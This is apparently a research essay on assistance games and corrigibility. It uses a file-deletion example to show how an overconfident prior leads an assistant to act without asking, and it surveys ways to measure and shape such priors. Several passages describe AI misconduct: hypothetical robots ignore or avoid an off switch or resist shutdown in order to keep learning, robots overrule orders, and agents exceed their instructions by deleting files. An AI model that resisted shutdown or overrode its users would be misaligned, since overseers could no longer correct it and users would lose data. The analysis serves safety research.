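Suppose an assistant assigns a 99% probability that a person who asks it to clean up a folder wants the files deleted, when the true figure is 90%. With the original payoffs, its expected value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.90 for deleting and 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89 for asking, so it deletes without asking. At the true rate, deleting is worth 0 and asking is worth 0.80. In every thousand requests, it destroys needed files in a hundred cases instead of the ten its prior predicts.

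### Where asking stops paying

Deleting files the user wants kept is a loss of 9, and asking first is a loss of 0.1. The assistant therefore asks if it thinks the chance that the user wants the files kept is above 0.1/9, or about 1.1%, and stops asking once its confidence in deletion passes 98.9%. The harm from overconfidence begins abruptly at this threshold. An assistant that believes 98% of users want deletion still asks, and its users do as well as if it knew the right figure. One that believes 99% do deletes without asking, and its users lose 0.80 per request.

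An error of this size is plausible. In Ali and colleagues' reference game, GPT-5-mini's average confidence was 99% and its accuracy was 91%. However, the task was to identify a grid of coloured squares, which is quite different from guessing a user's wishes.

Overconfidence makes deferring worse than acting only because asking carries a penalty. If there is no penalty and users always answer correctly, the off-switch theorem holds for every prior, so overconfidence makes deferring less valuable but never worse than acting. The assistant at 99% confidence would still gain 0.09 by asking, and a completely certain one would be indifferent. This is a good reply to the worry about overconfidence when the penalty is close to zero, as with a confirmation box before a deletion.

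Asking for permission is a weaker remedy for an overconfident prior when an agent works through a long task. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a forum post (CIRL is an older name for assistance games), describes a household robot that asks before picking up each mug or rinsing each plate. The robot would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. Suppose an agent cleans up a folder in 50 steps, the finished job is worth 1 unit of value, and each question loses 0.1 units. Asking at every step would lose 5 units, five times what the job is worth.

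The reply also assumes that users answer reliably. If they sometimes answer wrongly, the assistant may do better to act without asking, even if asking takes no time or effort. The last column of the table gives the highest rate of wrong answers at which such a question is still worth asking.

| Belief that the user wants deletion | Value of deleting | Value of asking (cost 0.1, correct answers) | Wrong answers a free question can tolerate |
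|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 95% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.9% |

The noisily rational human of Theorem 2 produces the same kind of switch. In the earlier example with a mean of 1, Δ fell from +0.21 to −0.13 when the standard deviation of the robot's belief fell from 2 to 1. The sign changes at a standard deviation of about 1.4, where the robot gives the action a 24% chance of being harmful. If the chance is lower than that, the robot does not wait, whereas any chance of harm would justify waiting for a rational human.

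If the true spread is 2 and the robot assumes 1, it acts and earns 1 on average. Waiting would have earned 1.21, so the mistake loses 0.21. The opposite mistake loses 0.13, because a robot that assumes too wide a spread waits for a person who often stops good actions. The losses from the two errors are closer here than in the folder example, where the loss from a wrong deletion is nine times the gain from a right one.

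An assistant can also become too confident when its prior is accurate. Suppose it correctly starts out 90% confident that the user wants the files deleted, but assumes that nine in ten people who want files kept would say so in their request. A bare "clean up this folder" then multiplies the odds on deletion by ten, from 9 to 1 up to 90 to 1. Asking is no longer worthwhile above 89 to 1, so the assistant deletes the files. If in fact nobody mentions the files they want to keep, the request carries no information about whether to delete, and the odds should have stayed at 9 to 1. The assistant's error is in its human model, so correcting the prior would not help.

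### Hearing an answer without deferring to it

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines how much a machine defers to a person when it allows that it may have misread them. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the first version, from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright has an expected value of 10, and asking first has an expected value of 18. In the second version the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. The expected values are now 40 for booking and 40.5 for asking.

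Rob may get the wrong answer because of a bad line or because Alice is not being frank. The second Rob stops deferring once the chance of a wrong answer passes about 1.2%, while the first Rob keeps deferring until it reaches almost 31%.

Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong and Alice says no to the second Rob. Bayes' rule gives an 84% chance that she does not want the hotel. Rob would still book it if it could, because the booking gains 45 on average if she wants it and loses 5 on average if she does not. Neth uses this case to separate deferring, which means carrying out the person's decision, from learning, which means hearing it and then choosing. Rob loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, since it can ignore it. An assistant can therefore ask a question without deferring to the answer.

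Some agents might prefer not to learn the answer. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem shows that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation, and the argument for deference uses similar reasoning. The theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth points out that developers may want agents that give extra weight to the worst outcome, or that don't assign exact probabilities to things they know little about. Under some of these decision rules, an agent can rationally avoid evidence because evidence is sometimes misleading.

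It is also hard to justify certainty that one will update correctly, because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth argues that any positive chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which an expected-utility maximiser should refuse free information. This bears on language models in particular, since they updated like Bayesians only some of the time in the martingale tests. It is unclear how often such situations would arise in practice.

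One motive for the off-switch game was that nobody can reliably write down the right reward function, so it is better to make the machine uncertain and let people correct it. Neth replies that the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down, and that once signals can mislead, "we do have to worry about Rob's prior".

### A small probability and none at all

An assistant recovers from a bad prior more slowly the less probability it gives the truth, and it never recovers if it gives the truth none. Preference fine-tuning with a weak penalty turned 9 to 1 odds that the user wants the files deleted into 729 to 1. Suppose the assistant expects users to answer correctly 90% of the time, so that each "keep my files" divides the odds by nine. From 9 to 1, the first correction makes the odds even and the second reverses them. From 729 to 1, reversing them takes four corrections. This assumes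 each correction is independent evidence, and the assistant will need more if it suspects the user is repeating the same mistake.

An assistant that starts with 729-to-1 odds that the user wants files deleted needs two corrections before it will ask first. When one answer in ten is wrong, asking is worthwhile only if the odds are below 40 to 1, and one correction lowers them only to 81 to 1. If the user objects only after seeing an empty folder, the correction comes too late, and an assistant that starts every conversation from the same weights will make the same mistake with the next user. Higher stakes can also lead the assistant to ask. If the penalty for an unwanted deletion were 200 instead of 9, it would ask even at 729 to 1, because the expected value would be 0.77 for asking and 0.72 for deleting.

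If the prior gives an objective zero probability, nothing the user says can raise it, and weighing the objective by its stakes doesn't help because the stakes are multiplied by zero. Training with log loss makes an exact zero unlikely, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to something that occurs approaches zero. A more likely cause is that the network cannot represent the objective at all, as when an assistant that can represent only houses meets someone who wants a bridge.

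An assistant with an overconfident prior can still look uncertain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, imagines an AI programmed to serve human preferences that announces it will fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour. Similarly, an assistant could be certain that the user wants a folder deleted and ask only whether to empty the recycle bin as well.

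### Missing features and an early check

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot whose model of human preferences leaves something out. In each round a person orders one of ten actions and the robot decides whether to follow the order. An action's value is a weighted sum of ten features. Only the person knows the weights, and the robot infers them from her noisily rational orders. With a correct model, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. It gains by overruling her mistakes, so it becomes less obedient as it learns, and the more she errs, the more it eventually gains.

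Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong list of features. With irrelevant features added, it was more obedient than it would have been with the true list, and it still beat a blindly obedient robot. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases people would have been better off with a robot that did as it was told. The robot probably treats orders that depend on a missing feature as mistakes. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards including too many features.

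Suppose the only feature an assistant knows is the share of files it deletes, and value is proportional to that share. Then the best action is always to delete everything or nothing, unless the user doesn't care at all. If the user orders it to delete half, no preference in its model would make that better than both of the other options. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its estimate of the user's preference weights will never carry out such an order.

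Comparing estimation methods separates the effect of the prior from that of the evidence. A robot that uses maximum likelihood has no prior and picks the weights that make the person's orders most probable. If the size of the weights is limited, it follows its first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. A robot that combines the orders with a prior may not, because a sufficiently lopsided prior can outweigh the first order. Misjudging how error-prone the person is doesn't change how the maximum-likelihood robot acts, but it can change how the robot with a prior acts, because its assumption about errors determines how much the orders count against the prior.

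A robot can check its model early by obeying every order for the first few rounds and testing, after each one, whether the weights it would infer from that order alone would lead it to the ordered action. If the model is adequate, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulations, with ten trial rounds, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing and equally well when none were.

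The check relies on the robot seeing the person's orders correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot whose model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. Whenever the person orders the good one, the robot records an order it predicted, so it passes the check with a perfect score. It then takes over and performs the bad one every time. An assistant whose model did not distinguish archiving from deletion would pass in the same way.

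### A switch that a faulty robot ignores

Carey's main examples test whether an off switch protects people from a robot with a mistake in its code. The person's preference θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe option is worth 1 either way. A risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has a 90% chance of having the correct reward function and a 10% chance of having one with a sign error, under which the risky option is worth 2 + 52θ.

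A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person orders, because it calculates that this option is better for either value of θ. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and those games alone lower the average payoff by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the average is negative whatever strategy the person adopts. A shutdown button doesn't change this, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

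If designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe option and then press the button if the robot disobeys. This earns 0.9 on average. The fix fails if the robot can avoid the area where the button works, which a faulty robot will do because it expects to lose value by being stopped. A large reward for being shut down makes even a correct robot shut itself down. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, a slight advantage to avoiding the button is enough to make it leave, and a slight disadvantage is enough to keep it within reach.

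Carey says that a faulty prior could cause the same trouble but does not work through a case. With these numbers, it would happen if every robot had the correct reward function but 10% of them were certain that θ is 0. Those robots would value the risky option at 2 and ignore all orders not to take it, so the person would lose 50 in the same 5% of games.

The robots need not be completely certain, either. Suppose a robot assumes that the person gives a random order 1% of the time. An order to take the safe option then multiplies the odds that θ is 1 by 199. The robot will still take the risky option if its prior probability for θ = 1 was below about 1 in 10,000, because it will conclude that the order was probably random.

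Carey concludes that the off switch should work even if the prior, the reward function or anything else contains errors, and recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately. The robot would also need no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and Carey's examples show that this is hard to arrange.

### Reading actions as messages

A person can lose control even when the robot gives her goal a substantial probability. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building example, a person and a robot have put down two blocks, and each will add one more, either at the side or on top. The person wants one of two shapes. The first needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, so a person who wants it could put her block in either place.

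A literal robot interprets a person's move as if she were building alone. Someone who wants the first of two shapes must start with a side block, while someone who wants the second does so half the time, so a side block doubles the odds of the first shape. If she wants the first shape but the robot initially gave it a 30% probability, a side block raises that to 46%. The robot still expects the second shape and puts its own block on top. If she starts with the top instead, the robot adds a side block. Either way, they build the second shape. Once the robot's initial probability for the wrong shape is above two-thirds, nothing she does prevents this, and having the robot assume that she is more rational does not help.

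A pragmatic robot assumes she chose her move to communicate her goal. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would do better to choose the top, because even a literal robot would then be sure of her goal. It therefore infers from a side block that she wants the first shape. It becomes nearly certain of this and completes that shape, whatever nonzero probability it gave that shape at the start.

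The proof covers games in which sending the message does not lower the person's payoff, and it takes the limit as people become perfectly rational. The result depends heavily on that limit when the prior is lopsided. The following figures use the noise level from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's plots for the imagined literal robot and count a correctly placed block as 1 point. If the robot starts with a 30% belief in the first shape, a person who wants the second loses 0.68 points by choosing the side, which she would probably notice. With a 1% starting belief, she loses 0.017 points. To overturn that 1% prior, the robot must assume that she would detect the difference and act on it 99 times in 100.

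People may also not be choosing their moves to communicate. If those who want the second shape choose at random between two moves that look equally good to them, half will choose the side, and the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, but answer that a pragmatic robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives someone who wants the unlikely shape some way to get it.

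### When the uncertainty runs out

An agent can also become confident by learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out an argument associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organisation, MIRI, has long been sceptical of the assistance-game approach. In the argument, an AI considers several possible objectives and believes that people know which is correct. When its programmers walk towards the off switch, it infers that the objective it thought most likely is wrong.

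Suppose an AI has narrowed the possible human objectives to two, which it considers equally likely. A compromise between them would achieve 0.4 under either, and people left to themselves would achieve 0.7, so the AI accepts being switched off. But it might instead be able to avoid the switch, watch people until it knows which objective is correct, and then achieve 1.0. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain. Making people's behaviour uninformative would not solve the problem, because the AI has a reason to defer only if their behaviour reveals what they want.

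If the AI's prior includes the true objective and its human model is right, it will learn that objective, and people will do better by their own standards than if they had switched it off. Arbital grants that a prior which reliably led to people's true values would reduce the alignment problem to building an AI with that prior. The deeper objection is that every prior anyone can currently write down seems likely to lead the AI to the wrong objective. The AI would then act as if it had a fixed, mistaken objective, and it would also resist changes to its prior. The AI loses its incentive to defer as it learns, whether its prior is good or bad, but this is dangerous only if the prior is bad. In a trained network, it is even harder to predict what the AI would end up learning, because nobody wrote the prior down.

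*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives a milder example. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions. It proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut off. It would comply in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it concludes only that the first action is bad, so it stays on and proposes the second. If the person can also answer "wait", the robot has no reason to ignore a shutdown order, because she would have said "wait" if any other action were worth trying.

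According to the post, this kind of failure is fairly reassuring because the robot pauses instead of carrying out the plan the person rejected. A commenter argues instead that human errors do limited damage if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the serious trouble comes from a wrong human model or a wrong prior. Carey's examples support the commenter, since the robot in the 100-round game has the truth among its hypotheses and fails gently, unlike the faulty robots.

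### Agents that exceed their instructions

This work studies robots that place blocks, follow simulated orders or exist only in a proof, not deployed systems. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents with access to real files and accounts exceeded their instructions. Overconfidence about what the user wanted could explain such cases, but a record of what an agent did cannot establish this, because an agent indifferent to the user's losses could behave the same way. The agent may also have lost track of the instruction partway through a long task, or learned in training to finish tasks rather than to serve anyone's wishes.

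Investigators would need more evidence to trace a case to the agent's beliefs about users. They could rerun the task and tell the agent how many users want each outcome. If its prior was the problem and it adopts the figure, it should begin to ask which outcome the user wants. They could also make a mistake more harmful to the user and see whether the agent then asks. This would distinguish an agent that gives the other outcome a small probability from one that gives it none, although an agent that ignores the user's losses for some other reason would also fail to ask.

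An agent that breaks an explicit prohibition needs a more extreme explanation than one that guesses wrong about a vague request. Under the folder payoffs, an assistant that reads "keep my files" and deletes them without asking must still put the odds that the user wants deletion above 40 to 1. If each clear statement from the user divides those odds by nine, they must have started above 360 to 1, or about 99.7%. Otherwise, the assistant thinks people often say what they don't mean, or its choice had little to do with what it thought the user wanted.

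## Ways to measure the prior of a trained model

An engineer who suspects that an assistant is 99.9% sure its users want files deleted can't look up that probability or infer it from the assistant's choices alone, because those choices depend only on the product of its prior and its payoffs. Any method of measuring the prior therefore needs a further assumption. The best way to check that assumption is to train a network on a known mix of objectives and see whether the method recovers the mix. Aswadi and colleagues did this with binary strings and recovered the uniform distribution they had used in training. Researchers have usually tested methods for full-scale language models less strictly.

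### Feeding a model its own answers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted a procedure that psychologists use on people. They told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asked about a man of that age in a fresh prompt. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior over lifespans.

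This works if the model answers by sampling from its posterior. Suppose that at some round the answers across all chains follow the prior p(θ). The program draws data d from p(d | θ), and the model then draws a new answer θ′ from its posterior p(θ′ | d). The new answers have the distribution

Σ_d Σ_θ p(θ) p(d | θ) p(θ′ | d) = Σ_d p(d) p(θ′ | d) = p(θ′)

which is the prior again. As long as the chains can move between all the possible answers, they approach this distribution from any starting point. The program's rule for drawing data must match the model's own assumption about how such data arise, or the chains may settle somewhere else.

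In the folder example, suppose the assistant has a 90/10 prior in favor of deletion and every chain starts with a user who wants the files kept. In each round, the program has the user mention a full disk with 40% probability if she wants deletion and 10% if she does not, and the assistant then guesses her objective. After one round, 86.9% of the chains have moved to deletion. The share is 89.9% after two rounds and then stays at about 90%.

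GPT-4's chains settled within one to eleven rounds. Zhu and Griffiths compared the results by eye with published charts of priors that psychologists had drawn from people in the same way, for quantities such as baking times and film lengths, and found them similar. They also tested the recovered prior against separate judgements that GPT-4 made about whether a protein switches a gene on. A Bayesian model that used the recovered prior had a typical error of 0.19, against 0.21 for one that treated all effect strengths as equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior gave a slightly larger error (0.27 against 0.26), although its predictions correlated better with GPT-4's judgements. Nobody knew GPT-4's prior in advance, so these checks make the results plausible but don't confirm them.

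### Chains that settle on a false prior

One task gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked how many heads to expect in 100. The program then flipped a coin with the predicted bias ten more times and gave GPT-4 the new results, repeating this to form a chain of predictions. Most chains ended close to 0% or 100% heads, consistent with a prior that coins are completely biased. Chains run with people end in much the same way.

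*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) offers another explanation. Suppose a model has no prior and predicts the share of heads it has just seen. Once a round of ten flips comes up all heads, the model predicts 100% heads in every later round, and the same happens with all tails. Every chain eventually reaches one of these two states. Because the expected number of heads stays the same from round to round, a chain that starts with three heads in ten ends at all heads 30% of the time. The chains would produce a distribution with two peaks that reflects the procedure and the starting points rather than the model.

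They address this by varying the starting point, since a chain that samples from a posterior eventually stops depending on where it began. GPT-4o mini failed this test on coins, and its results depended on the starting point in roughly the way copying would produce. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around 50% heads from every start. GPT-4o drifted to nearly 100% heads from every start, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only outcome where a chain could get stuck. On lifespans, all the models they tested passed. The method's reliability therefore depends on the question as well as the model.

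The test can also miss a failure that matters more for assistants, which is always naming the most likely objective instead of sampling. Suppose the assistant with the 90/10 prior does this. It answers "deletion" whether or not the user mentions the disk, so every chain reaches 100% deletion after one round, wherever it starts. An auditor would conclude that the assistant is certain. Preference fine-tuning tends to make models answer this way, so the method is likely to overstate the confidence of tuned assistants.

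Convergence alone is not evidence that a chain has revealed a model's prior. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it back and forth. Some chains fell into a small set of recurring sentences, and others kept producing new ones. Whether variety grew or shrank depended partly on the temperature and the first sentence. The convergence theorem does not apply to these chains because they have no step in which a program draws data from a known likelihood. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) considers chains in which each model trains on the previous model's output. It cites a proof that such chains amplify prior biases if in-context learning is approximately Bayesian, but in its own fine-tuning experiments, some features of the language did not change steadily in one direction.

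### Sampling replies and surveying users

A simpler method is to send the same ambiguous request many times, sort the replies by how they interpret it, and compare the share for each interpretation with a survey asking people who had just typed that request what they meant. The shares equal the model's prior only if the model picks interpretations in proportion to the probability it assigns them. Asking the model for a one-line guess at what the user wants is safer than counting real replies, because a real reply also depends on how good or bad its outcome would be. Even guesses can vary too little, as GPT-4o's answers did when it simulated one person at a time in Jang and colleagues' tests.

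The survey measures what users want, which an auditor needs to know to decide whether the model's prior is wrong. If 90 of 100 users say they wanted deletion, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 83% to 94%. The share who want their files kept is therefore well above 1.1%, the point at which asking becomes worthwhile. If all 100 wanted deletion, the true share who do not could still be 3%. To rule out 1.1%, the auditor would need about 270 users who all wanted deletion.

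### Asking the model for the number

An auditor can also ask the assistant directly what share of people who request a clean folder want the files deleted. The answer measures the prior behind the assistant's actions only if the model uses the same estimate when it acts.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested a similar assumption on medical predictions. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how much weight each patient measurement should have in a linear formula for predicting conditions such as heart disease, and had it state a mean and a standard deviation for each weight. They repeated this with 100 wordings of the task and pooled the answers into a stated prior. Then they had the model predict outcomes without any example patients, and fitted a linear formula to each batch of 25 predictions. The fitted weights from 500 batches showed the prior that the model seemed to be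 using.

They compared the two with the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It ranged from 0.15 for hypothyroidism to 0.39 for urinary tract infections. The weights behind the model's predictions often clustered near zero, as they would if the model had less information than its stated priors contained. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has the information but cannot apply it when predicting. The stated priors were informative. On private records of infections among people with dementia, which were not in the model's training data, formulas built on stated priors reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the data collection than formulas built on uninformative ones.

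The gap between the two priors may be partly an artefact. The spread of the fitted weights includes random variation in the model's answers as well as its uncertainty. Fitting a formula also assumes that the model predicts linearly, but once it had seen example patients, it did so reliably on only two of the five data sets. On one of those two, its updates were close to Bayesian.

The study planted no prior. Its one artificial task stated the true formula in the prompt, so a model could do well by repeating it. Kumar and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a planted test, because their models' descriptions of users reflected the motives in the training documents. The experiment showed that these descriptions reflect the direction of a planted change, but it did not test whether a model trained on a 90/10 mix would report 90/10.

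### Scoring every word

A reward model can score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method and applied it to ten open reward models, using the "greatest thing ever" question. Models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma scored about 256,000. Members of the same group later used the method to trace reward models' values to pretraining.

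Two small models from the same developer, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, showed the split between "love" and "freedom" that the later study examined. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code. Both models also scored words for minority groups near the bottom, which Christian and colleagues attribute to training data in which such words appear mainly in rejected answers. Few auditors would have thought to test for these low scores, but a full search doesn't require guessing where to look.

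The outside standard was a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the visitors was 0.29, so they put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Between two reward models it was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs. Reward models agreed with visitors less on the 100 items visitors rated lowest (0.08) than on the 100 they rated highest (0.19). If the same holds for requests, reward models will be a poor guide to which of two bad outcomes a user would mind more.

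These scores measure how highly a model rates each answer, which is closer to a payoff than to a prior. An auditor could get closer to a prior by asking "In one word, what does a person who says 'clean up this folder' want?" and converting the scores into shares with the Bradley-Terry formula. That assumes the scores for one-word answers are on the same scale as the comparisons the model learned from, which is doubtful because annotators mostly compare whole replies. Word frequency would also distort the shares. Even after allowing for how positive a word is, common words scored higher in five of the ten models on the "greatest" question and in eight on a question about the worst thing. A rare wish that takes a rare word to describe would therefore tend to score too low.

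Longer answers are too numerous to score one by one, so Christian and colleagues searched for high- and low-scoring ones with an algorithm that swaps tokens. Many of the strings it found were ungrammatical. The researchers also read next-word probabilities from fine-tuned language models, but words like "The" and "A" dominated. An auditor can avoid this by listing the possible interpretations first and comparing only their probabilities.

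### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the only approach that researchers have tested on language models trained with a known answer to recover, but that answer was a reward rather than a prior over objectives. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned small Pythia models with a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. The recovered reward predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy.

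In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. For each prompt, they generated one completion from the tuned model and one from the model before tuning, and assumed that the planted reward favoured the tuned model's completion. They described each completion by its average internal representation and modelled the reward as a weighted sum of those features. They then used Bayes' rule with a Bradley-Terry likelihood to infer a distribution over the weights. They split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

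On Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, the recovered reward ranked pairs correctly 75% and 77% of the time for toxicity, and about 73% for helpfulness, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining the original model with the reward recovered after two or more rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the planted reward did. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". The recovered distribution was also far better than a toxicity score at identifying completions affected by irrelevant keywords that the researchers had inserted.

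The distribution in this method represents the auditor's uncertainty about one reward function. It narrows as the auditor collects more data, even if the assumed form of the reward is wrong or the model itself remains quite unsure what each user wants. In one comparison, five rounds produced a much narrower distribution than one round but no better accuracy (75.2% against 76.0%). *Learning from Failures* (2025) proposes using the cases where a fit fails as constraints to rule out some of the rewards that explain the same behaviour. Even a perfect fit would not separate the model's beliefs about users from its payoffs. The method of Bou and colleagues also needs the model as it was before tuning, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial assistant.

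### Probing for a model of the user

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's internal activations. To look for a model of the user, an auditor collects conversations with two kinds of user whose wishes are known, records the activations, and trains the probe to tell the two apart. Christian and colleagues mention research that trains probes on the layers that RLHF changed most. Those layers would be a sensible place to look for altered assumptions about users.

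A probe can show whether the network distinguishes the two kinds of user after several messages, but it cannot measure the prior directly. If everyone types the same four words, the activations are the same for everyone. A probe trained on equal numbers of both kinds of user will then output 50%, and one trained on a 90/10 mix will output 90%, because the output depends on the mix in the auditor's training data, not on the network's prior.

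The auditor can learn more by intervening on the activations. If she shifts them in the direction that the probe associates with wanting files kept, and the assistant begins to ask before it deletes, that is evidence that the network uses this information when it acts. The size of the shift needed indicates how far the assistant was from asking, but converting it to a probability requires a separate calibration.

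### What an audit for deference needs

To learn whether an assistant will ask before deleting in the situations it already faces, an auditor can count how often it asks. The prior matters when the stakes or the users are about to change. Even then, she does not need the whole distribution for a single action, because Wängberg and colleagues' five statistics and the penalty for asking are enough.

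A researcher can set some of the payoffs by stating them in the prompt. Suppose deleting files the user wanted deleted gains 1, deleting files the user wanted kept loses L, and asking first loses 0.1. If the assistant trusts users' answers and thinks a fraction p of users want their files kept, it should ask whenever p × L is greater than 0.1. The researcher raises L until the assistant starts asking. If it starts at L = 10, its p is 1%, and if it starts at L = 100, its p is 0.1%. If it never asks, it either thinks no users want their files kept or ignores the stated payoffs.

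The result depends on how much the assistant trusts answers. An assistant with a p of 0.1% that expects 5% of answers to be wrong will not switch until the loss reaches about 158, and an auditor who assumed it trusted answers completely would put its p at 0.06%. To measure that trust, she can ask for the assistant's odds before and after a user says "keep my files". If the odds on deletion fall from 9:1 to 1:1, the assistant treats such an answer as 90% reliable. The procedure assumes that the assistant adopts the payoffs it reads and chooses consistently. She could test this by planting different priors in copies of a model and checking that the switching points move as predicted.

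### Reaching rare readings

Sampling is worst at finding rare readings, and those with high stakes are the most dangerous to miss. If a reading has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 1-in-1,000 reading has a 10% chance of appearing in 100 replies and a 63% chance in 1,000, and it takes 2,995 replies to reach 95%. Sampling the final answers of 100 chains, as in the GPT-4 study, would usually miss such a reading.

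As the loss from a mistake grows, asking becomes worthwhile at lower probabilities, and the number of samples grows in proportion.

| Loss from an unwanted deletion | Asking pays if the chance exceeds | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one sighting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.1% | about 270 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

These figures apply to one request, and an audit would cover many. They also assume that the model samples readings of the request in proportion to the probability it assigns them. If it always gives the most likely reading, collecting more replies will not reveal the others.

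Estimating the probability of a rare reading takes even more replies than seeing that reading once. Measuring a 1-in-1,000 reading with a standard error of 10% of its value requires about 100,000 replies. The auditor can use fewer by adding hints to the request. If the hints multiply the odds of the rare reading by 100, its probability rises to 9.1%, and 1,000 replies give roughly the same precision. She then divides the measured odds by 100 to recover the original odds. The factor has to be the one by which the hints change the model's odds, so she would first measure it on a request where both readings are common.

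Direct questions and word scores depend less on the number of samples, because the auditor can name a rare reading and get a figure for it directly. But for direct questions she has to think of the reading, and for word scores it has to fit into one word. A model's stated figure for something that happens once in 1,000 cases may also be little more than a guess. Raising the stakes in the prompt reveals rare readings through the assistant's choices, but she still has to name the harm.

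Strong hints can also reveal an interpretation that the model gives zero probability. An assistant that initially gives an interpretation a probability of 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 91% after hints that multiply its odds by 10,000. If the assistant's answer has not changed, either it cannot represent what the user wants or it gives the hints far less weight than the auditor assumed.

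## Ways to shape the prior

If an audit shows that an assistant underestimates how likely users are to want their files kept, the developer can change the goals the network trains on, the behaviour that training rewards, the labels or the written instructions. She can also add rules that apply regardless of the network's estimate of what users want.

### Choosing the goals

Log loss turns the training distribution into the prior, so a developer who trains an assistant with simulated users can choose the prior by deciding how often each kind of user appears. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for ambiguous questions, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. Each question comes with a list of interpretations and their probabilities.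 A program draws one interpretation and gives it to a language model, which plays the user and asks the assistant the ambiguous question.

Berant and colleagues gave every listed interpretation the same probability. For the folder request this would produce a 50/50 prior, wider than the true 90/10. Under the original payoffs, an assistant that starts at 50/50 needs four hints in favour of deletion before it deletes without asking, while one that starts at 90/10 needs two. A developer might accept the extra questions as a safeguard, but the assistant would underestimate how many people want deletion.

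Rare users are harder to train on. If one user in 1,000 wants something unusual, 10,000 training conversations contain about ten examples. The developer could draw such users 100 times as often, giving the network about 900 examples, and divide their rewards by 100. These changes cancel, as the weights did in the proof that behaviour does not reveal the prior, so the best policy stays the same. If part of the network predicts goals with log loss, its loss on these users would also need to be divided by 100, or it would learn that 9% of users have the rare wish.

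The main weakness is that the network learns only what somebody could list. The Minecraft assistant has the same limit, because its data set contains houses but no bridges. In the question-answering data, each question has 2.4 interpretations on average. Berant and colleagues found that some of these interpretations were implausible, so they kept only questions where Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human annotators about whether the question was ambiguous. This removes bad annotations, but it may also remove ambiguities that Gemini misses, in which case Gemini's narrow prior shapes another model's training data.

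### Rewarding the whole conversation

To credit questions with the benefit that ratings of single replies miss, Berant and colleagues let the conversation run until the simulated user has an answer, and then compute

reward = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant reads α and β in its prompt and chooses whether to answer, ask, or answer several interpretations at once. If a question would raise accuracy by 10 points on average, asking is worthwhile as long as α is below 10.

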